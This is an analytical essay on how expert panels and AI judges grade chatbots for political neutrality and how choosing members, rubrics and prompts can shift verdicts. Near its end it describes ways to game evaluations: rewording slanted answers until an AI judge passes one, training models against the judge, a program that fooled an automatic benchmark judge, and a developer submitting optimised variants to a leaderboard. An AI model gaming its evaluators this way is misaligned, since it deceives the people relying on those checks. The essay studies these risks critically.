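Requiring both camps to approve the framing makes sense only if some framings are more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. Moderate views are political positions too, so the midpoint between left and right isn't neutral. Saying nothing can favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance, over others. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because a decision's consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden.

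There are also technical obstacles to neutrality. Developers train models on human writing and ratings that contain political biases. And a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer, because its answers vary randomly.

These arguments rule out a perfectly neutral answer, but a panel only has to decide whether one answer is more neutral than another. Fisher and colleagues accept this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree," and propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality. The examples in this table are illustrative, and the drawbacks come from their paper.

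| Approximation | Example for "Should my state require voter ID?" | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Users lose information, and refusing only one side creates a bias |
| Avoidance | It lists the states that require ID | This may frustrate users, and stating how things are can look like approval |
| Reasonable pluralism | It gives all the reasonable arguments | Someone has to decide what is reasonable, and weak views may look strong |
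| Output transparency | It takes a position and labels it as one | A labelled opinion can still influence users |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives the same answer to everyone | It ignores what a particular user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It adopts the user's own political leaning | It can reinforce what the user already believes |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Knowing about a bias may not protect users from it |
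| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings | Users may be confused, and some of the chatbots may spread misinformation |

Two graders could agree about everything an answer contains and still disagree about whether it is neutral, because they are using different approximations of neutrality. For example, a labelled opinion passes under output transparency but fails under reasonable pluralism. If a rubric's only criterion is that an answer be "neutral", each grader has to choose which approximation to apply.

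Fisher and colleagues also recommend a "Political Nutrition Label", which would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions instead of giving a single score. They suggest that the label could list who developed and evaluated the model, which would help readers read a verdict as the view of a particular panel. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

In a test of how four models from 2024 and early 2025 handled political questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers to political-opinion prompts, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21 percent. GPT-4o also classified all the answers, including its own, and a human check of 15 answers from each set of questions found 75 percent agreement with its classifications.

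The researchers had to decide beforehand which questions deserved several viewpoints, and they describe these choices as subjective. They wanted direct answers about statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so they judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet too cautious for presenting several viewpoints on them 68.8 percent of the time. But the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, and a free-market economist grading an answer about that right might well have preferred to see both sides.

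## Can developers or advocates get the verdict they want by choosing the panel?

A free-market economist and a human-rights lawyer may grade the same answer about paid holidays differently, and whoever recruits the panel can often guess this in advance. Recruiters can therefore influence a verdict without asking anyone to change a grade. Their influence depends on how closely members' grades follow the members' politics and how the panel turns grades into a verdict.

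### Nine votes on one answer

Suppose nine people vote on whether a chatbot's answer about voter ID laws is neutral. The answer leans slightly left, so each left-leaning member passes it with probability 0.8 and each right-leaning member with probability 0.3. They vote independently, and an answer needs five votes to pass. For a panel with six left-leaning members and three right-leaning ones, the chance of a pass is the sum over every combination of votes that reaches five:

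P(pass) = Σ P(i of the 6 pass it) × P(j of the 3 pass it), for all i + j ≥ 5, ≈ 0.83

| Left-leaning members, out of nine | Average share of votes to pass | Chance that a majority passes it | Chance if each side votes as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80% | 98% | 80% |
| 6 | 63% | 83% | 80% |
| 5 | 58% | 71% | 80% |
| 4 | 52% | 56% | 30% |
| 3 | 47% | 40% | 30% |
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 30% |

In this table, replacing three of the six left-leaning members with right-leaning ones cuts the chance of a pass from 83 to 40 percent, even though no member changes their mind. The average share of votes for a pass falls by only 17 points, so majority voting magnifies the effect of the replacements. If each side votes as a bloc, only the replacement that reduces the left-leaning members from five to four changes the verdict.

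These members vote alone. Discussion could make composition matter more, and the best evidence comes from American appeals courts, which assign judges more or less at random to panels of three. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and colleagues counted the votes of judges appointed by presidents of each party. Overall, Democratic appointees voted in the liberal direction about half the time and Republican appointees about four times in ten. When all three judges were appointees of the same party, the figures were roughly six in ten for Democrats and one in three for Republicans, so the gap more than doubled. Judges who sat with two appointees of the other party voted more like those colleagues.

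A lone judge from the other party can point out that her colleagues are misreading a precedent, or threaten to say so in a published dissent. She may also go along with a decision she dislikes because dissenting is a lot of work. Sunstein and colleagues found exceptions. In abortion and death-penalty cases, judges voted along party lines regardless of who else was on the panel, and in criminal appeals the appointing president's party made little difference to how they voted.

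If AI grading panels behave similarly, one dissenter on a panel that discusses its grades may influence the other graders as well as casting her own vote, so leaving her off could change the results more than the table suggests. On topics where people hold their views as firmly as judges do on abortion, discussion may not change any grades.

### Ways to move the verdict

An organiser can move up or down that table in several ways, and some of them look like ordinary good practice.

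The organiser can define who counts as an expert. Recruiting American surgeons instead of psychiatrists, for example, would probably turn a panel that is about three-quarters Democratic into one that is about two-thirds Republican, and she could truthfully say that she picked no member for their politics. If Democrats vote like the left-leaning members above and Republicans like the right-leaning ones, a panel of nine randomly chosen psychiatrists would pass the answer 87 percent of the time, and a panel of nine surgeons 42 percent.

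She can also pick individuals whose published work makes their votes predictable, which can defeat a party quota. For example, she could seat four left-leaning members and five right-leaning members who disagree with their party about voter ID and would each pass the left-leaning answer with probability 0.6. This panel has a right-leaning majority but passes the answer 89 percent of the time.

An organiser can also shift the verdict by removing graders as unreliable, which looks more innocent. On a panel of five left-leaning and four right-leaning members with the original probabilities, a left-leaning member's vote matches the panel's verdict 73 percent of the time and a right-leaning member's 52 percent. An organiser who drops the two members who match least often will probably drop two from the right. The chance of a pass then rises from 71 to 85 percent, and to 94 percent if she drops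 all four. Inter-rater agreement also improves, which makes the panel look more reliable. Matching the majority is a poor test of carelessness when the members' politics differ, although graders can be careless and those who are need to be removed.

An organiser who can't control one panel might commission several and publish the result she prefers. A panel with three left-leaning members passes the answer 40 percent of the time. If she commissions three such panels and their verdicts are independent, there is a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6³) that at least one passes it.

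If the panel's standard exists as an AI judge, developers can also train a chatbot against it or try different wordings until one passes. If the judge wrongly passes 10 percent of slanted answers and its errors are independent, a developer who tests 20 wordings of the same slanted answer has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one through. In practice, similar wordings tend to produce similar errors, which lowers this figure. But training, unlike random rewording, can search systematically for whatever the judge misses.

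### Forum AI's case against counting heads

Forum AI has published four principles for choosing its experts. Experts should reason dispassionately about disputes whatever their own views, and they should have public reputations to protect. The company believes that its experts, as a group, exercise better judgment than current AI systems on hard political questions. Finally, it mixes types of expert. On a disputed military strike, for example, a former policymaker might best understand official signals, while an investigative journalist might be better at spotting second-hand reports.

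Forum AI says that bipartisan representation matters, but that striving for a "perfectly balanced nose count" can get in the way of finding independent thinkers. Whether this is right depends on how much its experts' votes differ by party. Suppose they differ only slightly, with left-leaning members passing the voter ID answer with probability 0.6 and right-leaning members with probability 0.5. The chance of a majority pass is then 66 percent with six left-leaning members and 58 percent with three, so insisting on party balance would change little and might keep a better candidate off the panel. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the party count matters a great deal. Forum AI could test this with its experts' grades, but it has not published them by party.

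It is also harder to check whether experts are dispassionate than to check their party. Party registration is a crude measure, but outsiders can look it up. People tend to find those who share their assumptions more reasonable, so a recruiter who leans one way could sincerely believe that most dispassionate experts do too.

Forum AI argues that "quiet capture" and pressure are harder with prominent people because they have spent decades building their reputations. This is plausible for bribery, or for a developer pressuring a former cabinet secretary to approve a bad answer. But reputation offers no protection against an organiser who picks people for the views they already hold, since she never has to pressure them.

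The argument also works only if the public knows how each expert graded. Forum AI says that its pool contains no anonymous raters, but readers of the NewsBench launch post can't connect any grade to a name. When grades are public, concern for reputation can also make experts grade less fairly. A conservative commentator who tells his audience that a chatbot was fair in criticising a Republican president may lose more followers than he would by marking the answer down.

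### What Forum AI sells

Forum AI evaluates AI developers' products and also offers them training data. Its *Expert-in-the-Loop* mentions the company's "retrieval or training data offerings" and invites anyone building AI systems that need "expert-level training data" to get in touch. In a post about why they started the company, the founders say that when they find gaps across several AI systems, their experts fill them with original content.

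Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) also reports that Forum AI charges a monthly fee for evaluations and supplies data that AI companies can use to train models to handle delicate questions. A conference biography, HumanX's *Campbell Brown*, says the company helps AI labs, enterprises and government contractors. None of these pages names a customer, so they don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, whose chatbots NewsBench graded, has bought anything from Forum AI.

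Selling both evaluations and data for fixing chatbots' faults gives Forum AI opposing incentives. Finding many faults helps it sell the data, but harsh grades may offend the companies that pay for evaluations. Its harsh results for all four chatbots fit the incentive to find faults, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the chatbots made many mistakes.

Training data could distort the comparison even if nobody at Forum AI adjusts a grade. Suppose one developer buys material the experts wrote and trains its chatbot on it. The chatbot will probably learn which arguments these experts include and which sources they trust, then score better with an AI judge tuned to the same people. Part of the improvement may come from better answers, but part may come from matching these experts' preferences on questions where equally good experts would disagree.

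Forum AI says that credible evaluation requires "institutional separation" from the companies under evaluation and from government. It is more separate from developers than their internal teams are, because no developer employs its staff, but a developer that is a customer can still influence it.

According to Axios, Forum AI pays some of its experts, others hold equity in the company, and others take part because they think being cited by popular chatbots would help their brand. An expert who hopes ChatGPT will cite her has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, though there is no evidence that this has changed a grade.

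### Fights over who advises

The best-documented fights over who sits on a panel concern advisers rather than people who grade chatbots, though one did involve a chatbot. In August 2025, Meta settled a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. Meta's AI had falsely said that he took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Under the settlement, he became an adviser to Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI.

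Someone a chatbot has described falsely may notice errors that its developers missed. But Starbuck got the position through a lawsuit, and he already had strong views about what counts as bias. The appointment gave a critic from one side a way to reach the company's engineers. It doesn't show that he or Meta changed any test result.

Governments provide clearer examples of advice changing after a panel's membership changed. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members, citing conflicts of interest and a loss of public trust, and named eight replacements two days later. Several of them had criticised vaccines or pandemic policy. In December, the new committee voted to drop its longstanding recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. Kennedy's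 critics believed he had chosen the panel for its conclusions, while he maintained that the old one had been too close to industry.

In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions about climate change, and they wrote a report arguing that warming would do less economic damage than commonly believed. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report that July when it proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal. Five dissenters can write a useful critique of a field, but a regulator could present this one as the Energy Department's assessment of the science.

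Both panels faced lawsuits under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it performs. Agencies must also guard against inappropriate influence by whoever appoints the members, and generally hold open meetings and keep public records.

The act doesn't say which points of view to count or how many members should hold each. American appeals courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce the balance requirement. In a 1989 case about a food-safety committee, three judges in Washington each wrote a separate opinion, and one thought the requirement gave courts no standard to apply. The Fifth Circuit later held that courts could enforce the requirement, but the Ninth Circuit declined to enforce it for a group of trade committees.

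In January 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the Energy Department had violated the act. The department had dissolved the climate group the previous September, a few weeks after environmental groups sued. In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had probably broken the law in remaking the vaccine committee, and suspended the appointments of 13 members and the committee's votes. Murphy counted at most six members with meaningful experience in vaccines. In this preliminary ruling, he treated balance as a matter of expertise as well as opinion.

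Both decisions came months after the panels had given their advice. The act also covers only committees that a federal agency establishes or uses. It might apply if an agency convened outside experts to grade contractors' chatbots, but a company like Forum AI or Anthropic can choose whomever it likes for its own panel.

### Attacks on the grader

Critics who can't choose a grader's staff may try to drive away its customers. NewsGuard employs journalists to rate news outlets out of 100. It uses nine published criteria and sells its ratings to advertisers, consumers and AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026).

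NewsGuard gave a score of 20 to the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump. In WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), a Newsmax spokesman says that NewsGuard exists to cut off conservative outlets' advertising revenue and describes NewsGuard co-founder Steven Brill as a longtime Democratic donor.

NewsGuard's scores don't simply follow party lines. Truthdig's *Trump’s FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* cites a Wall Street Journal editorial comparing four outlets' scores. Fox News scored 69.5 and the liberal MS NOW 49.5, while the conservative National Review scored 92.5 and CNN 80. Four outlets are too few to rule out a lean across the thousands it rates. Truthdig adds that NewsGuard's other co-founder, Gordon Crovitz, is a former publisher of the Journal, so the Journal's editorial writers weren't entirely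 disinterested.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had accused the company of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. In September, the FTC approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard (2026) called this restriction a "blacklist" in the lawsuit it filed the following February.

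The FTC withdrew its demand for records in April 2026. By then it had extended its restrictions on customers through a settlement with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. They may no longer direct advertisers' money based on judgments about an outlet's accuracy or journalistic standards unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC told the court that this had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard".

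A district judge refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm. The FTC repeated this argument on appeal in August (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). The appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm on October 6 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, had more success fighting a similar demand. *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (Chen and Moore, 2025) reports that a judge blocked the demand in August 2025 after finding that it was probably retaliatory. The FTC later settled and promised not to issue a similar demand, according to *Fight, Don't Fold*, an article by the group's president in The National Memo.

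The FTC's defenders can argue, whatever NewsGuard's politics, that if a few advertising companies rely on the same ratings, one rater's mistake can cut an outlet's income from all of them at once. But regulators who restrict the use of the ratings can put a rater out of business without showing that any score was wrong.

*Truthful AI* (Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed standards for truthful AI and institutions to judge whether systems met them, but warned that political or commercial interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda. NewsGuard and the FTC accuse each other of much the same abuse. An AI grading panel would be an even more attractive target if government contracts depended on its verdict, because one change to its standard could affect millions of conversations.

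### Changing the definition or the prompts

An organiser who selects the panel usually controls the rubric too. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the definition of bias affects ratings. In the study, 354 Americans each rated six news articles from a set of 300, scoring four kinds of bias from 1 to 6 using randomly assigned definitions. The 24 definitions covered three concepts of each kind of bias, with a short and a long version of each concept.

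The choice of definition affected scores most for linguistic bias. Three groups rated articles from the same set. People looking for biased word choice gave an average score of 3.77, those looking for grammar that obscures who did what gave 3.40, and those looking for demeaning labels gave 2.97. Lengthening a definition without changing its concept made little difference.

Wessel and colleagues used three alternative definitions of political bias, based on slant, coverage or framing, and the choice of definition moved the average by at most 0.19 points. This effect was smaller than for the other three kinds of bias they studied, and political bias is the kind that an AI neutrality panel looks for. Raters who used the same definition also agreed most on political bias, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for the other kinds.

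The researchers also report that raters' own political orientation had an effect statistically equivalent to zero, within 0.10 points. If that limit applies to each step on their eight-point political scale, as is usual in this kind of model, the most liberal and most conservative raters could still differ by up to 0.7 points, much more than the 0.19-point effect of changing the definition of political bias. In that case, the result doesn't show that the definition matters more than the panel's composition.

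Averages can also hide partisan disagreement. The articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, so if conservatives gave higher scores to left-wing articles and liberals gave higher scores to right-wing ones, the two groups could have the same average while disagreeing about nearly every article. The participants were also paid members of the public, and trained experts might respond differently to both politics and definitions.

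AI judges were more sensitive than people to the definition of political bias. Changing it moved GPT-4o's average by up to 0.76 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by up to 0.40. Both were general-purpose models not tuned to experts' grades, but the result suggests that rewriting a criterion could change an AI judge's verdicts more than a human panel's.

In the nine-member example, rewriting the rubric can change the panel's pass rate as much as replacing members. Suppose a stricter definition of neutrality makes every member 17 percentage points less likely to pass the voter ID answer. The panel with six left-leaning members then passes it 41 percent of the time, about as often as a panel with three left-leaning members does under the old definition.

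The choice of prompts can matter even more. Dropping the Washington Post's writing instructions and fringe questions cut GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers from 80 to 16 percent. An organiser can also lower a chatbot's failure rate by adding questions on uncontroversial topics. A chatbot that slants 40 percent of its answers about elections and none of its answers about household appliances would fail 40 percent of the questions on an election test, but only 10 percent on a test with three appliance questions for every election question.

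Published tests of AI answers give stronger evidence that prompts and rubrics affect the verdict than that panel composition does. This is partly because researchers can easily rerun a test with new prompts but rarely have the money to recruit a second expert panel. A proper comparison would vary the prompts, the rubric and the panel members' politics on the same chatbots, and no study has done this. Panel composition can also affect the prompts and the rubric, because experts often help to choose the questions and write the rubric.

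### What has happened and what only could

There is no publicly known case of a developer or advocacy group packing an expert panel to get a better grade for a chatbot, or of an organiser dropping dissenting experts or hiding an unfavourable panel's results for that purpose. These methods remain only possibilities, although governments have plainly chosen advisers whose views they knew.

Gaming is well documented on leaderboards where the public grades the answers. Deshmukh (2026), in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, recounts how Meta submitted a specially optimised version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers. The version Meta released to the public reportedly performed worse. Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. LMArena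 disputed some of the paper's conclusions.

Meta could choose which model voters saw and which result to publish, even though it had no influence over who voted. A developer could make the same choices with a perfectly balanced expert panel.

AI judges can also be very easy to fool. For *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that gave every question the same irrelevant reply, with text designed to confuse the judge. It achieved a win rate of 86.5 percent on a popular benchmark of general helpfulness. A judge tuned to experts' reasoning might resist such a crude attack, but a model could learn to exploit subtler weaknesses through ordinary training, even if nobody intended to cheat.

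Selective reporting is harder to establish. Deshmukh notes that 63.2 percent of the benchmarks companies highlight when releasing models are each used by only one developer. Developers may be choosing tests on which their models score well, or they may be building products for different purposes. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* warns that without shared definitions, it is hard to know whether models are improving or only appear to be.

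The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that expert panels are not manipulated, because outsiders could rarely detect it. They would need to know who graded which answers, whom the organiser removed and why, and whether the organiser had commissioned other panels.

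## Which panel designs make the choice of members matter less?

Outsiders rarely learn how an organiser chose a panel, so it helps to use a design that makes the verdict depend less on that choice. The organiser can fix each camp's share of the seats, pass an answer only when opposing camps agree, let opponents or a lottery pick the members, adjust the grades for how strict each member is, or publish enough detail for readers to recount the votes. News raters, social networks, arbitrators and political scientists already use designs like these, but few people have applied them to AI answers.

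### Quotas

Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news outlets for bias and reliability, uses a strict political quota. At least three of its 40 analysts rate each article, including one each from the left, centre and right (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026, *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*). They usually meet on a video call, and each scores the article alone before seeing the others' scores. Bias runs from −42 (left) to +42 (right) and reliability from 0 to 64. If the three scores are within eight points of each other on both scales, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If the scores are still too far apart, a second panel rates the article.

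Suppose the left-leaning analyst gives an article −2 for bias, the centrist −6 and the right-leaning analyst −14. They have to discuss their scores, and if the right-leaning analyst moves to −10, the average becomes −6 instead of −7.3. We can't tell from the average whether she noticed a mistake or simply gave way to her two colleagues. Otero and colleagues say that analysts' scores are usually close whatever their politics, with a standard deviation of about three points. But they don't report this figure separately for each political group, and some of the closeness may come from the discussions.

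A quota depends on labeling each analyst's politics accurately. Ad Fontes relies mainly on how analysts describe themselves, but it also asks for their positions on 23 topics, from gun rights to Social Security, uses public quizzes such as the Political Compass, and has analysts classify their colleagues. Colleagues may notice that a self-described centrist always scores like someone on the left. But the company still decides whom to hire, and it can fill the right-leaning seat with a firm conservative or a mild one. In the example above, if a milder analyst had given −6 from the start, the average would have been −4.7 without any discussion.

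The quota also covers only politics. Journalists, teachers and librarians are the most common backgrounds among the analysts, and three such people might all miss an error about governors' legal powers. An organiser who wants each of three political camps represented in each of four disciplines needs at least 12 seats. Some would be hard to fill, since Democratic historians outnumber Republican ones by more than 30 to one at leading American universities.

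Some views don't fit on a left–right line. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues each, from a list of 20. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main divide between liberals and conservatives. A panel with equal numbers of each could therefore be lopsided when it grades an answer about the death penalty. Organisers can avoid this by choosing members according to their position on the question itself, but they would then need a new panel for each topic.

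An organiser who can't recruit equal numbers can give the camps equal weight instead. In the earlier nine-member example, left-leaning members pass a slightly left-leaning answer about voter ID with probability 0.8 and right-leaning members with probability 0.3. The chance that the panel passes it depends on the aggregation rule:

| Rule | Six left-leaning members of nine | Three left-leaning members of nine |
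|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 83% | 40% |
| The two camps' approval rates average at least half | 70% | 74% |
| A majority in each camp | 19% | 6% |

If each camp gets equal weight, the number of members from each hardly matters. Requiring a majority in each camp also makes results differ less between panels, but only because the answer then fails nearly every time. Neither rule helps if the organiser picks right-leaning members who like the answer.

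### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Bridging can work without anyone labelling the graders, as it does on Community Notes, where X's users write and rate corrections. Wojcik and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Birdwatch* (2022). It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The rater term is high for people who find most notes helpful. The algorithm estimates the viewpoints, which are numbers, from who tends to agree with whom. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) cautions that positive and negative values don't stand for named political camps. When a rater and a note have viewpoints of the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. The note term is the approval that the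 other terms don't explain. X typically shows a note if this term is above 0.40, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose ten equally generous people rate three notes. Eight lean left, with a viewpoint of −1, and two lean right, with a viewpoint of +1. The general mean is 0.5.

| Who finds the note helpful | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note term | Note term if the average rater counts as neutral |
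|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the left | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Only the right | 0.2 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

For the note that only the left likes, the algorithm predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for a right-leaning one. The raters' viewpoints explain all the ratings, so the note term is zero. Eighty more left-leaning raters would raise the average rating to 0.98 but leave this note term at zero. Only the note that everyone likes passes the threshold.

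The last column shows a problem. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves that ratings alone can't reveal which raters are neutral. The first version of the example puts neutrality halfway between the camps. But someone could equally treat the average rater's viewpoint, −0.6, as neutral, which would put left-leaning raters at −0.4 and right-leaning ones at +1.6. With a note term of 0.3, the predicted ratings for the left's favourite note are still 0.5 + 0.3 + (−0.4 × −0.5) = 1 from left-leaning raters and 0.5 + 0.3 + (1.6 × −0.5) = 0 from right-leaning ones. Both versions fit every rating perfectly, but in the second the left's note ranks well above the right's.

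A penalty on large numbers determines which version the algorithm uses. Gamba and colleagues show that this penalty puts the neutral point between true neutrality and the average rater. In their simulations, it was about halfway when the raters' overall lean was modest. At the halfway point, the left's note in the example would have a term of 0.15 and the right's −0.15. Bridging therefore shrinks the larger camp's advantage without removing it, and an organiser who adds extra raters from one side still gains something. Gamba and colleagues studied the core of the algorithm without X's extra checks, and they assumed that neither side's notes are better on average.

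X also gives each rater only one viewpoint number, which can't show that someone is left-wing on taxes and right-wing on abortion. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes each rater with 200 numbers instead. That captures more kinds of disagreement, but Gamba and colleagues' proof extends to models with more dimensions, and someone would have to choose a neutral point for each dimension.

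Gamba and colleagues suggest using outside information. For instance, experts could label some notes in advance, which would fix the neutral point at the experts' own perspective, or the system could check whether a note cites sources. The system could also directly require high approval from each side. An expert panel can apply this requirement fairly easily, because the organiser can ask members about their politics.

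### Unpublished notes and manipulated ratings

Bridging rejects or delays most of what people submit. Of the 1.85 million notes that Selvam and colleagues counted on X up to January 2025, only 7.9 percent had earned "helpful" status, and 88.1 percent still needed more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours before a note appeared, and reports that Meta, which uses a similar system, published about 6 percent of its notes.

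Many of those notes may not be worth publishing, so Truong and colleagues simulated notes whose quality they knew. In simulations that resembled X, the algorithm left more than 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished under every condition they tried, even when all raters were honest. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 percent of the published ones were unhelpful.

The algorithm did far better in a smaller simulation in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, missing 1.3 percent of the helpful ones. However, these raters and notes were not polarised, and the notes varied less in quality. An expert panel can copy that simulation's most useful feature by having every member grade every answer. On X, by contrast, people choose what to rate, and in the Birdwatch pilot their partisanship strongly predicted their ratings.

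Dishonest raters can also distort which Community Notes appear. Truong and colleagues found in simulations that 5 to 20 percent of raters could keep good notes from appearing by marking them down. X filters out raters who often miss the consensus, but this stopped working in the simulations once about 12 percent of raters were dishonest, because their ratings had begun to change the consensus. Selvam and colleagues studied how a coordinated group could make opposing camps appear to agree. They estimate that fewer than ten ratings could lift up to 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the threshold for appearing. Four of these researchers work on Community Notes, and X has since added countermeasures.

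Verifying the members of an expert panel keeps out fake accounts, but the panel is still vulnerable to strategic voting, especially if it is small. For example, if approval requires a majority in each camp and one camp has three members, two of them can block any answer.

People don't necessarily try to game a rating system when they can. Ziv Epstein, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) asked 984 Americans how much they trusted various news sites, and told half of them that their answers would inform social media ranking algorithms. Those who were told this gave slightly more polarised ratings but distinguished mainstream outlets from fake ones just as well. But they had little to gain from one survey, and a company whose government contract depends on a panel's verdict has much more at stake.

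### Bridging applied to AI answers

Stray and colleagues used a form of bridging to grade chatbots. They took questions about the 20 issues from Reddit, collected answers from five companies' models and asked people how much they approved of each answer, rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They averaged approval separately for each side of an issue, so the number of people on each side didn't affect the result. They call an answer neutral if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's, and if the two sides' approval is as close to equal as possible.

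| Type of answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, a short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, which suggests that a panel could require approval from both without rejecting every answer. Equal approval isn't enough, because the two sides liked Grok's usual answers about equally, yet on nearly every issue another type of answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

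However, the participants judged whether they approved of the answers, and nobody checked the facts. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values, where fact-checking matters less. Their best-performing format is also easy to copy, so a developer could train a chatbot to write a paragraph for each side whether or not the question warrants it. Some participants already saw this as false balance, including one who wrote of the two-paragraph answer on school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

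Stray and colleagues suggest building simulated survey respondents to score new answers automatically. This would make it practical for developers to train on bridging scores, but that training would carry the same risk as training against any AI judge.

### Letting opponents or a lottery choose

The two sides in an arbitration often help choose the arbitrator, for example by taking turns striking names from a list. A developer and one of its critics could choose graders the same way. Suppose the list has seven experts, who would pass the voter ID answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Each side strikes the two it likes least, which leaves 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. A majority of these three would pass the answer 55 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if the developer had picked all three and 21 percent if the critic had.

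But whoever writes the list still has a lot of influence. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the same strikes would leave a panel that passes the answer 86 percent of the time.

The procedure for choosing members also matters. In veto-rank, a common method, both sides strike names and rank the rest at the same time. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) describes problems with this method. One risk is that each side leaves a careless candidate, whom neither wants, for the other to strike. With five candidates and two strikes per side, she is selected if the two sides strike the four others. De Clippel and colleagues propose that one side draw up a shortlist and the other choose from it, so that the second side knows what the first has done. Their experimental results agreed with the theory.

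Letting each side strike candidates works best when a dispute has exactly two sides. If a conservative group faces the developer, nobody represents users who think the chatbot leans right. Each side will also tend to strike people with clear published views, who may know the most about turnout. And graders who want to be chosen again have a reason to give middling grades that offend nobody.

A lottery avoids these incentives. The organiser publishes a pool of qualified experts and draws the panel at random, so she can't pick individuals. Chance can still produce a lopsided panel. If a large pool is evenly split between two camps, about half of all nine-member draws will have at least six members from the same camp. Drawing separately within each camp prevents this and also stops the organiser from filling a conservative quota with the mildest conservatives she knows.

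An organizer who draws panel members at random can still influence who enters the pool, or keep drawing until she likes the result. To rule out redraws, she could announce in advance that she will use a future public random number, such as a state lottery result. She should also report who declined, since busy or cautious experts may refuse more often in one camp than in the other.

### Correcting for strict and erratic graders

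Even a fairly chosen panel can include an unusually strict member. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), run from the University of Gothenburg, has the same problem on a much larger scale. About five experts grade each country and year on questions such as freedom from political killings, which is scored from 0 to 4. One expert may give a 3 to the same conditions that another would give a 2.

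Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain how the project adjusts for this. Their model assumes that each expert perceives a country's true level with some error, then compares what she perceives with her own cut-offs:

perceived level = true level + error

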